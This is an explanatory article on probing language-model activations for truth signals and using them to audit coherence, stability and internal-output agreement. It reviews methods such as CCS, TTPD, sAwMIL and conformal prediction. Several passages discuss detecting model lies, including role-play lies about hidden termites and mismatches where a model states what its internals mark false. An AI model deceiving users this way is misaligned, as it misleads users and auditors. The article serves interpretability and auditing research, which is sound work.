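# Internal truth representations in language models as signals for auditing consistency

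## What is an internal truth representation, and what would an audit look for in it?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers. Since 2022, researchers have reported that a simple classifier, given only those numbers, can often separate true sentences from false ones. The pattern the classifier picks up is a candidate for an internal truth representation. Under the stricter definition in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the model must tag a sentence as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, and use that tag to compute its output.

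An audit examines a model on behalf of people who have to rely on it. The usual method is to ask the model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right, but this leaves gaps. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants, recommends whom to hire and gives reasons. The reasons may read well but have little to do with the computation behind the recommendation, which could depend on race or gender. Tests for deception have a related problem. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that evaluators define deception relative to beliefs, which presumes that the model has some. If the model's internal numbers carry a usable truth signal, an auditor can compare that signal with the model's answers and also check whether the signal is consistent with itself.

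### Tokens, layers and activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana".

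An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a ten-token sentence produces about 1.3 million numbers in either model.

Information in a language model flows only forwards, so only some words' activations can represent whether a sentence is true. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the model computes the activation for "Riga" from the text up to that word, so it cannot depend on "Latvia". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, conclude that the words before "Latvia" cannot carry a truth value for the sentence, though they found that common probes assign confident labels even to words like "the" and "of".

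In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment to find where a model represents truth. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to label the claim true or false. They then reran the prompt many times, each time replacing one activation with the matching one from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the answer shifted towards "true". Swaps had an effect at three places: the city name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the very end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They reasoned that the activations at the end of the statement hold a summary of the whole claim and probably its truth value.

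A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes an activation as input and outputs a label or a score. To build one, a researcher runs thousands of labelled statements through the model, records the activation at a chosen layer and token, trains the classifier to predict the labels from these activations, and tests it on new statements. The probe receives only the activation, not the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person accepts a claim.

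A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If activations had only two numbers, each statement would be a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose the true statements gather at the upper right and the false ones at the lower left. An arrow from the false points to the true points is a truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it a new point falls. The geometry is the same with 4,096 numbers. Researchers disagree about how best to fit the weights and whether two labels, true and false, are enough.

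A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In OPT-6.7b, one of the two models Azaria and Mitchell tested, probes on the 20th layer averaged 71% accuracy and probes on the last layer averaged 64%. They had expected a difference like this because the last layer is mostly used to choose the next token.

Three papers founded this line of work, using models that are small and old compared with the strongest systems of 2026. In December 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for a truth direction without labels by requiring the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to the same question to add up to one. Averaged over five models, their probe reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. In April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 labelled sentences on six topics. They trained on five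 topics, tested on the sixth, and got average accuracies of 71% to 83% depending on the model. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark studied very simple statements in models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers scored above 95% on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

### Three kinds of consistency

Coherence concerns the truth values a model assigns at one time. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the plainest violation: holding both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Probabilities can also be incoherent. If a probe outputs 0.9 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation, the two add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Herrmann and Levinstein also count agreement across paraphrases as part of coherence, because two wordings of one claim must share a truth value.

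A truth assignment is stable if it stays the same when an auditor changes something irrelevant. Suppose a probe labels "The city of Surat is located in India" as true. The auditor then lets "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" count as true, although neither place exists. This has no bearing on where Surat is, so if the Surat label changes, the assignment was unstable. The experiments in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) use changes of this sort. On the standard Bayesian view, new evidence ought to shift a person's confidence, so a truth assignment that no evidence in a prompt could change would also be faulty. A stability test therefore depends on the auditor judging correctly that the change was irrelevant.

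Internal-output agreement is the match between the truth value read from a model's activations and the one the model states. There is a mismatch if, for example, a probe labels "The sun orbits the Earth" false while the model answers that it is true. Burns and colleagues deliberately produced mismatches by placing a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. In the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the stated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The effect was not general, since most of the other models they tested kept answering correctly despite the misleading questions.

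A mismatch also doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Azaria and Mitchell point out that a model generates one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. Pluto was once the smallest planet, so a model is likely to begin a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest", but few endings make that sentence true. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The activations at the end of such a sentence could well mark it as false, but by then the model has already generated it.

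The phrase "semantic uncertainty" has two meanings in this literature. In work on truth representations, it means doubt about what a statement means or whether it has a truth value. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list typical cases: statements about entities absent from the training data, contested claims, and claims too underspecified to judge. In research on hallucination (fluent but false output), the phrase usually refers to a measurement. The researcher samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy, a measure of spread, across the groups. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cite 2024 work by Farquhar and colleagues that uses uncertainty estimates in this way to detect inconsistent answers.

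How consistently a model answers a question doesn't show whether the question has an answer. A model might place Norminsk, a town that doesn't exist, in Russia ten times out of ten, so the entropy of its answers would be zero. Asked for the population of Tiztoutine, a real town in Morocco, it might give ten different figures, even though that question has an answer.

### Equal accuracy, unequal coherence

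Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in consistency, as an invented example shows. Both models label ten statements about cities, each written in three ways: in its original wording ("The city of Surat is located in India"), as a paraphrase ("Surat is an Indian city") and as a negation ("The city of Surat is not located in India"). Model A makes six errors because it is consistently wrong about two cities across all three wordings. Model B also makes six errors, but on six different cities: two in the original wording, two in the paraphrase and two in the negation.

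| | Original correct | Paraphrase correct | Negation correct | Cities with contradictory labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Model B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The models score the same on every measure of accuracy, even when the test includes the rewordings. But for six of the ten cities, a user could get a different verdict from Model B by rephrasing the question.

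An auditor can also count contradictions without an answer key. Each contradictory set of labels contains at least one error, so Model B must have made at least six errors in thirty, whatever the facts about the cities. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. Nobody knows whether it is even or odd, but a probability of 0.8 for each cannot be right. Counting contradictions cannot expose Model A's two mistakes, however the statements are reworded, because those mistakes are coherent.

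### Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria

All of this assumes that the probe detects truth rather than something correlated with it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each criterion is a matter of degree.

To count as accurate, a probe must correctly label most of the statements whose truth the model should have learned in training. Test sets must therefore consist of settled, unambiguous claims. This excludes statements like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although they are the kind an auditor would most like to test. Among the remaining claims, truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Azaria and Mitchell's data, for instance, had no sentences with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set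 of common facts, the accuracy of such probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that the original classifier was trained only on affirmative statements, but this cannot fully explain the failure, which persisted when the probes received some training on other negated sentences.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a probe on Qwen 3 8B with an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper still warns that its probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

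Coherence requires a probe's labels to be logically consistent, or nearly so, and its graded readings to obey the rules of probability. The probe must also handle compounds, so if it works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author", it must work on the two joined by "and". Coherence can be checked without an answer key, but it is a weak test because other properties can resemble truth. For example, "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like truth under negation. Herrmann and Levinstein attribute the fragility of Burns and colleagues' method, which relied on coherence alone, to such properties.

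For an audit, the most important property may be uniformity, which means that the same probe works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. An auditor has to train the probe where the answers are known and then apply it where they are not, which is unjustified without uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the truth direction for statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for their negations, though the two aligned in later layers. Statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" had opposite truth directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but shared one in the 70-billion-parameter model. Uniformity may therefore improve with scale, but this evidence comes from only two sizes of one model family.

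Use means that the model's output depends on the state in the way it would depend on a belief. Researchers can test this by altering the state. If they push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model asked what to take out into the rain should stop recommending an umbrella. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test, shifting activations along a truth direction and recording whether the model changed its label for a statement. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 a complete reversal, their best direction for LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. However, a direction derived from probable and improbable text with no factual claims scored 0.70 and 0.54, respectively. True statements in that test were mostly also probable, so part of the effect may come from probability rather than truth.

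Researchers disagree about whether a state that met all four criteria would be a belief. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational systems, which break norms of coherence, from arational ones, such as toasters, to which no such norms apply. They argue that a model trained only to predict text may be arational too, because its internal states need only help with prediction, whether or not they are true. They add that further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a requirement as well. In reply to a related sceptical argument, Herrmann and Levinstein say that a system can track truth as a means to another goal, as humans do even though evolution selected them for reproduction. An auditor can leave much of this open, because contradictory labels make a model unreliable whether or not it has violated a norm.

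*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* raises a more practical challenge. It finds that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models, so a probe has to provide information that asking the model does not.

The November 2025 version of the paper by Dies and colleagues says such an audit should help models preserve coherent truth assignments, instead of optimising only the accuracy of their output. The paper's current abstract more cautiously offers stability analyses as a complement to accuracy benchmarks. In the earlier wording, "coherent" has to cover stability as well as consistency, because the experiments measure how many true statements lose that label once statements about places like Norminsk count as true. A model could pass that test with labels that contradict one another, provided the contradictions were the same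 before and after. An audit therefore needs to check both whether a model's truth values are consistent with one another and whether they stay the same when nothing relevant to them has changed.

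## How is a truth value read from activations, and are two values enough?

An auditor has to obtain a model's truth values before checking whether they agree with one another. The simplest method is the mean-difference probe that Marks and Tegmark proposed, in which the truth direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Three true statements lie at (4, 3), (6, 3) and (5, 6), and three false ones at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 4). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 2), and their difference, (3, 2), is the truth direction. To score a statement, the probe multiplies its first number by 3 and its second by 2, and adds the results. The true statements score 18, 24 and 27, and the false ones 5, 11 and 14. The threshold is 16.5, the score of the point halfway between the averages.

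Marks and Tegmark also describe a corrected version that accounts for how much each number varies among statements with the same truth value. In the example, the second number has three times the variance of the first within each group, so the correction divides its weight by three. This changes the direction to (3, 0.67) and the threshold to 12.5. For a new statement at (1, 8), the plain probe gives 19 and labels it true, while the corrected probe gives 8.3 and labels it false. A two-valued probe has to output one of the two labels, even though this point is so far from all six training statements that there is little basis for either.

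The usual alternative is logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates true from false training statements. Marks and Tegmark argue that this boundary can tilt away from the truth direction when another property of the text partly overlaps with it. In their tests, the two methods were about equally accurate, but changing activations along the mean-difference direction affected the model's output more.

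### Why negation needs a second direction

Both methods can fail on sentences with "not" if the training data has none. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may happen because a model represents how closely two names, such as "Paris" and "France", are associated. A close association goes with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood after "not". This fits a related measurement in LLaMA-2-70B, where the truth of statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability the model assigned to them, and −0.63 when the statements were negated.

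*Truth is Universal* models the problem with two directions. The general truth direction, G, points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, P, does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones, so that the false ones lie further along it than the true ones. The model of an activation is:

activation ≈ topic average + t × G + t × p × P

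Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Least squares finds the G and P that leave the smallest total squared error. With G = (1, 0), P = (0, 1) and a topic average of zero, four statements about Paris look like this:

| Statement | t | p | Activation | Score along G | Score along G + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
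| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |

In affirmative statements, G and P always change together, so a probe trained only on those statements learns their sum. The probe separates the first two rows perfectly but gives the last two the same score. If P were longer than G, the probe would label the negated statements backwards. This failure on negated statements fits the near-chance accuracy that Levinstein and Herrmann found when they added negations.

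The resulting probe is called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). Training first estimates G, then uses logistic regression to find a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative sentences from negated ones. It projects each activation onto these two directions and fits a final logistic regression to the resulting pair of numbers. The second number allows the threshold to differ slightly between affirmative and negated statements. The final classification does not use P, but estimating P keeps it from distorting the estimate of G.

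On unseen topics in LLaMA3-8B, TTPD reached 93.9% accuracy, close to the mean-difference probe (92.2%) and logistic regression (94.6%). It outperformed both in role-play, where the model might play an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. The first author hand-sorted the model's replies into 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. TTPD, trained only on simple factual statements, classified 93.8% of these correctly, compared with 90.5% for mean difference and 79% for logistic regression.

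The two directions also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for statements in German, but they captured only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations. When the researchers removed both directions, another direction still separated true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained on a single topic can learn a direction like this and score well on that topic.

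### Three assumptions behind two-valued probes

TTPD uses more than one direction but still returns only true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that this leaves no category for "neither" statements, which have no real-world truth value or concern things the model cannot know about. They attribute the problem to three assumptions they find throughout the literature.

One view is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, so any loss of support for a statement is a gain for its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead use two thresholds. They count a statement as true if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports the negation strongly enough, and neither if both fall short. A single axis could reasonably represent ignorance at its midpoint, because under ordinary probability a model with no idea where a town lies should give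 0.5 to a claim about its location and 0.5 to the negation. Whether activations are arranged that way is an empirical question.

Researchers also use dataset labels as a proxy for what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no grounds for treating it as false. A probe trained on such labels may then reproduce the researchers' labels instead of the model's. Its scores are also hard to interpret. Mapping raw scores to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't make them probabilities, and a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe separates the classes badly.

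The remaining assumption is that the last token carries the truth value. Evidence from short, isolated sentences supports this, including Marks and Tegmark's activation swaps. They read the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself, so that true and false statements ending in "China" appeared together. However, they also noticed that the largest LLaMA-2 model stored summaries at punctuation less regularly. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad show that the last token can give the wrong value when the text continues. In one example, a question followed a false statement. The mean-difference probe gave 0.39 at the statement's full stop, which correctly counted as false, but 0.95 at the question mark, which counted as true.

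### How the sAwMIL probe works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a probe, sAwMIL (Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning), to avoid all three assumptions. It treats a statement as a bag containing the activations of all its tokens at one layer, and the whole bag gets a single label. For a probe that detects truth, a true statement is a positive bag, meaning at least one of its tokens carries the signal. Every other statement is a negative bag, in which no token carries it.

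Training begins with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible gap. It is trained to give scores of at least +1 on the positive side and at most −1 on the negative side. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or less, but for a positive bag the requirement applies only to the average score. A positive bag of ten tokens has to average at least −0.8, which is the average when one token scores +1 and the other nine score −1.

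This first classifier then relabels the tokens in the positive bags. It scores each one and marks a fixed top fraction as positive, but only if the token belongs to the part of the sentence that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" but not "Riga" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All remaining tokens become negative. A second, ordinary support vector machine trains on these individual tokens, and its weights give the final direction. The researchers therefore have to mark where each claim is settled, but only in the training data. This is easy in sentences built from a template and would take more work in free text.

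They repeat the procedure three times to get one probe each for true, false and neither statements, which separates that class from the other two. A softmax then combines the three probes' scores. It rescales each score with learned constants, raises e to the power of the rescaled score, and divides each result by the sum of all three. The output is three positive numbers that add up to one, for example 0.7 for true, 0.1 for false and 0.2 for neither.

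### Conformal prediction

Nothing so far guarantees that statements scored at 0.7 are true 70% of the time, even though these numbers look like probabilities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add conformal prediction, which replaces a single label with a set of plausible labels. It needs a calibration set of labelled statements not used in training.

For each possible label, the method computes a nonconformity score, which is high when the label fits badly. It subtracts the highest probability among the other labels from the label's own probability, subtracts that difference from 1, and halves the result. In the example, "true" gets (1 − (0.7 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.25, "neither" gets 0.75 and "false" gets 0.8.

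Suppose the calibration set has 99 statements, and the researchers have computed the nonconformity score of each one's correct label. Forty of these scores are 0.25 or higher, so "true" fits the new statement at least as well as the correct label fits those forty statements. The p-value also counts the new statement itself, so for "true" it is 41/100, or 0.41. If six calibration scores are 0.75 or higher and four are 0.8 or higher, the p-value is 0.07 for "neither" and 0.05 for "false". The method keeps every label with a p-value above 0.1, so the prediction set contains only "true".

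A second statement has probabilities of 0.5 for true, 0.1 for false and 0.4 for neither. The nonconformity scores are 0.45, 0.7 and 0.55. If 25, 7 and 18 calibration statements score at least that high, the p-values are 0.26, 0.08 and 0.19. Both "true" and "neither" stay in the set, so the probe abstains. It also abstains when the set is empty because every label fits worse than almost all the calibration statements.

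With a cutoff of 0.1, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. This holds only if the calibration statements and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source. An auditor who calibrates on cities and then tests medical claims loses the guarantee. "Correct" also means correct according to the dataset. Conformal prediction can flag statements that fit badly, but it can't show that the labels match what the model has learned, so the problem with Bissau remains.

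### The experiment and its results

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open-weight models of about 3 to 15 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. All date from 2024 and are far smaller than the strongest models of 2026. The researchers built three datasets, each with affirmative and negated statements:

| Dataset | Statements | A neither statement |
|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 7,252 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
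| Medical Indications | 6,903 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word Definitions | 8,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

The neither statements are all synthetic. A program counted which short groups of letters follow one another in real names and sampled new names from those counts. The researchers then removed any that turned out to exist. Of 500 invented city names, 310 were not found in a geographical database, and 219 of those were not found in a web search either.

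The results use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every label is right and 0 when the labels are no better than random. Averaged over the 16 models, with no abstentions allowed, the three-way sAwMIL probe scored as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicine | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medical Indications | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
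| Word Definitions | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

The probe trained on Cities scored best within its own domain and transferred worst to other domains. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suspect that the probe overfits to such a narrow dataset, and they attribute the better transfer of the Word Definitions probe to that dataset's wider range of topics. The medical probe did better on cities than on new medical statements, which suggests that the medical statements are harder. Models this small may not know many of the drugs' uses, in which case the dataset's labels would not match what the models know.

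Allowing the probes to abstain raises their average score on unfamiliar domains from 0.63 to 0.82 for those trained on cities, from 0.76 to 0.88 for those trained on medicine, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for those trained on words. The higher scores cover only the statements that the probes labeled, so an auditor would also need to know how many they skipped.

To compare two-valued probes on the same task, the researchers added conformal prediction to them and counted every abstention as "neither". In the default Llama-3-8B model, the mean-difference probe confidently labelled most of the "neither" statements about cities true or false. If ignorance lay in the middle of a truth axis, statements about invented things such as Staakess would have fallen between the regions for true and false, but most fell inside them. Other two-valued probes often made the same mistake. For these models, two values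 are not enough to separate statements about invented things from ordinary facts.

The contribution of the bags of tokens is less clear. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained a three-way support vector machine on the last token alone. Its scores within a domain were comparable to sAwMIL's when it was tested on only the last token. Its performance dropped when it was tested on every token, and sAwMIL then outperformed it in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. So most of the gain on short, isolated statements probably comes from training with a third label. The bags matter more when an auditor doesn't know where in a text the claim ends.

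### Are truth and falsehood opposites?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the direction of the probe for true statements with that of the probe for false ones. The two directions would be 180 degrees apart, with a cosine of −1, if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis. They were less opposed than that in both three-way probes, and less opposed in sAwMIL than in the support vector machine. The effective rank of each pair, which ranges here from 1 for a single shared axis to 2 for fully independent directions, was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the support vector machine. They conclude that models encode truth and falsehood as related concepts, not as opposites.

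The design of the probes weakens that conclusion. If true statements sit at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, −1), then truth and falsehood are exact mirror images. A mean-difference direction from "everything else" to "true" is (1.5, 0.5), and the matching direction for "false" is (−1.5, 0.5). These are about 143 degrees apart rather than 180, because both also point away from the "neither" statements. Training both sAwMIL probes to reject ordinary words such as "city" and "of" is another reason for their directions to be less opposed. The angles are good evidence that "neither" statements don't sit at the midpoint between true and false, but weaker evidence that truth and falsehood themselves are asymmetrical.

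### Does the model use the direction?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether models use what a probe finds, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave each model the start of a statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the last token's activation in both directions along the probe's truth direction and measured how the log probability of the correct ending changed. Because a crude shift might disturb every possible ending, they also measured this change for a random token sequence of the same length.

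Suppose a push towards "true" raises the log probability of "Latvia" by 0.5 and a push the other way lowers it by 0.3, a difference of 0.8. If the same pushes change the log probability of the random sequence by +0.2 and −0.1, its difference is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from 0.8 leaves 0.5 as the effect specific to the correct ending. The researchers divided this effect by the leftover variation in the data, took the absolute value and pooled the results over all 48 combinations of model and dataset.

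| Probe | Smaller push | Larger push | Significant effects, larger push |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL | 0.350 | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.329 | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| Support vector machine | 0.253 | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Mean difference | 0.068 | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |

The smaller push was one standard deviation of the probe's scores, and the larger was three. The 95% confidence intervals of sAwMIL and TTPD overlap heavily, so TTPD, which was trained only on true and false statements, found a direction with about as much influence as the one found by the three-way sAwMIL probe. The weak result for mean difference may not contradict Marks and Tegmark, who found that this direction had the strongest effects, because the experiments differed. Marks and Tegmark edited activations at the end of a finished statement and recorded whether the model called it true, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad edited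 activations in an unfinished statement and recorded which word came next.

The test shows that these directions affect the choice of the next word beyond random disturbance. It doesn't establish that the model uses a truth value. By Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own argument, "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value yet. A random sequence is also an easy control, because a direction that favoured any plausible country would raise "Latvia" relative to random tokens. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would show whether the direction favours the correct country or any plausible one. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a direction that made correct endings less likely when pushed towards "true" would count as a success. The researchers steered only along truth directions, so the test doesn't show whether the models use the signal for "neither".

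### Reading the path across layers

All the probes discussed so far read one layer at a time. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) propose reading how activations change between layers. For every token, they subtract the activation at each layer from the activation at the next. They reason that much of an activation records which words are present and stays fairly constant across layers, so subtraction removes much of that part and leaves what each layer adds. They feed the differences, in order, to an LSTM, a small neural network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. The LSTM outputs the probability that a candidate answer to a question is correct.

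They trained the trajectory classifier on one benchmark at a time and tested it on others, covering science questions, common sense and reading comprehension. In Llama-3.1-8B, it transferred better on average than a linear probe on the middle layer for all eight training sets, by margins from less than one to about 12 percentage points. On individual benchmarks, it sometimes lost to the probe by more than the paper's word "marginal" suggests. After training on CommonsenseQA, for example, it scored 59.5% on HellaSwag, while the linear probe scored 73.5%.

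Comparing variants of the method indicates where the gains come from. The table gives average accuracy on the other benchmarks after training on either the harder or the easier part of ARC, a set of science questions.

| What the classifier reads | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer | 70.5% | 71.0% |
| Differences at one layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
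| Differences at all layers, last token | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| All differences, order discarded | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| All differences, in order | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| All raw activations, in order | 83.6% | 76.6% |

Reading several layers and keeping them in order both help, but the subtraction has a less consistent effect. Raw activations did slightly better than the differences after training on either part of ARC, but after training on another benchmark, OpenBookQA, they reached only 69.9%, compared with 76.8% for the differences. The LSTM has 4.76 million parameters, so it may work out part of the answer from the activations instead of finding a truth value already there. It gives an auditor no single direction to use for steering, and Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the features it learns are hard to interpret.

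*TRACE* (2026) gives an example of how a single layer can mislead, using a question from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One answer rejected the question's premise and six repeated astrological stereotypes. All 15 models ended up favoring a stereotype, but in each of them the truthful answer gained support at some earlier layer before losing it. In Gemma-3-27B this happened only in the first few layers, while in Phi-4 the support peaked at layer 25. One question is little evidence of how common the pattern is, but a probe fixed at a single layer could have missed the support for the truthful answer in some of these models and caught it in others.

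Neither approach addresses the third truth value. Damirchi and colleagues deliberately used multiple-choice benchmarks, where the correct answer is unambiguous, so their classifier has no category for a claim that is undefined or that the model cannot judge.

### Are invented names a fair stand-in for ignorance?

The case for a third value therefore rests mainly on synthetic statements, but a probe could separate these from the rest by detecting unfamiliar names, without any signal about whether the model has support for the claim. Every "neither" statement in the three datasets uses made-up names, while every true or false statement uses real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad sharpened this contrast by keeping only cities with at least 30,000 inhabitants and discarding drugs and diseases whose names never appeared in several large collections of text.

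Invented names that copy letter patterns from real ones look less strange, but they are still new to the model. Good transfer between domains doesn't rule out that a detector is responding only to unfamiliarity, because "Staakess" and "greging" are equally unfamiliar. A detector of unfamiliar names could still help an auditor who wants to know whether a model has ever encountered the subject of a claim.

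When a model lacks the support to judge a claim, the words in the claim are usually familiar. The model may have learned the name of a town but not its population, or learned about a drug and a disease but not whether one treats the other. The claim may also concern something that happened after training, or experts may disagree about it. Negation adds another difficulty. If there is no city of Staakess, some people would call "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" true, though the dataset counts it as neither true nor false.

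Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their synthetic statements need further validation, and suggest testing on events after a model's training cutoff and on texts that reflect human uncertainty. A direct test would vary familiarity and support separately, using well-known names in claims the model cannot judge, such as next year's election results, and rare but real names in claims it judges reliably. If the "neither" probe labelled only the first group as neither, it would be detecting a lack of support, and if it labelled only the second, it would be detecting rare names.

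## Do internal truth values obey logic and probability?

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes would produce all of them. For statements that are each either true or false, this gives the following conditions:

| Relation | Condition | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | A 0.9, not A 0.4 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 | A 0.7, B 0.8, both 0.4 |
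| Disjunction | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | A 0.5, B 0.4, both 0.2, either 0.8 |
| Alternatives of which exactly one is true | The probabilities add up to 1 | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 |

The negation rule needs adjusting for "neither" statements. A three-way probe might give "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" a probability of 0.1 for true, 0.1 for false and 0.8 for neither, and give its negation the same three numbers. The two probabilities of "true" add up to only 0.2, which is consistent if neither sentence has a truth value. With three values, the probability that a statement is true must equal the probability that its negation is false, and both must have the same probability of "neither".

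Betting on incoherent readings can guarantee a loss. Suppose someone treats the readings in the first row as fair prices for tickets that pay £1 if a statement is true. They pay £0.90 for a ticket on the statement and £0.40 for one on its negation. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose £0.30 whether or not the statement is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. By a theorem that goes back to Bruno de Finetti in 1937, probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

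Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. In one example, a model forecasting a share's return on the next trading day gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, leaving a profit of 0.0111. This profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts add up, which is to raise each of the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lower the third by the same amount.

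### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues turned the negation rule into a way of finding a truth direction without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They write each yes-no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activation of the last token. From each activation they subtract the average for its group, so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe then outputs a probability of truth for each version, p₁ and p₂, and training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

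loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term penalises incoherence and the second indecision.

| p₁ | p₂ | Incoherence | Indecision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

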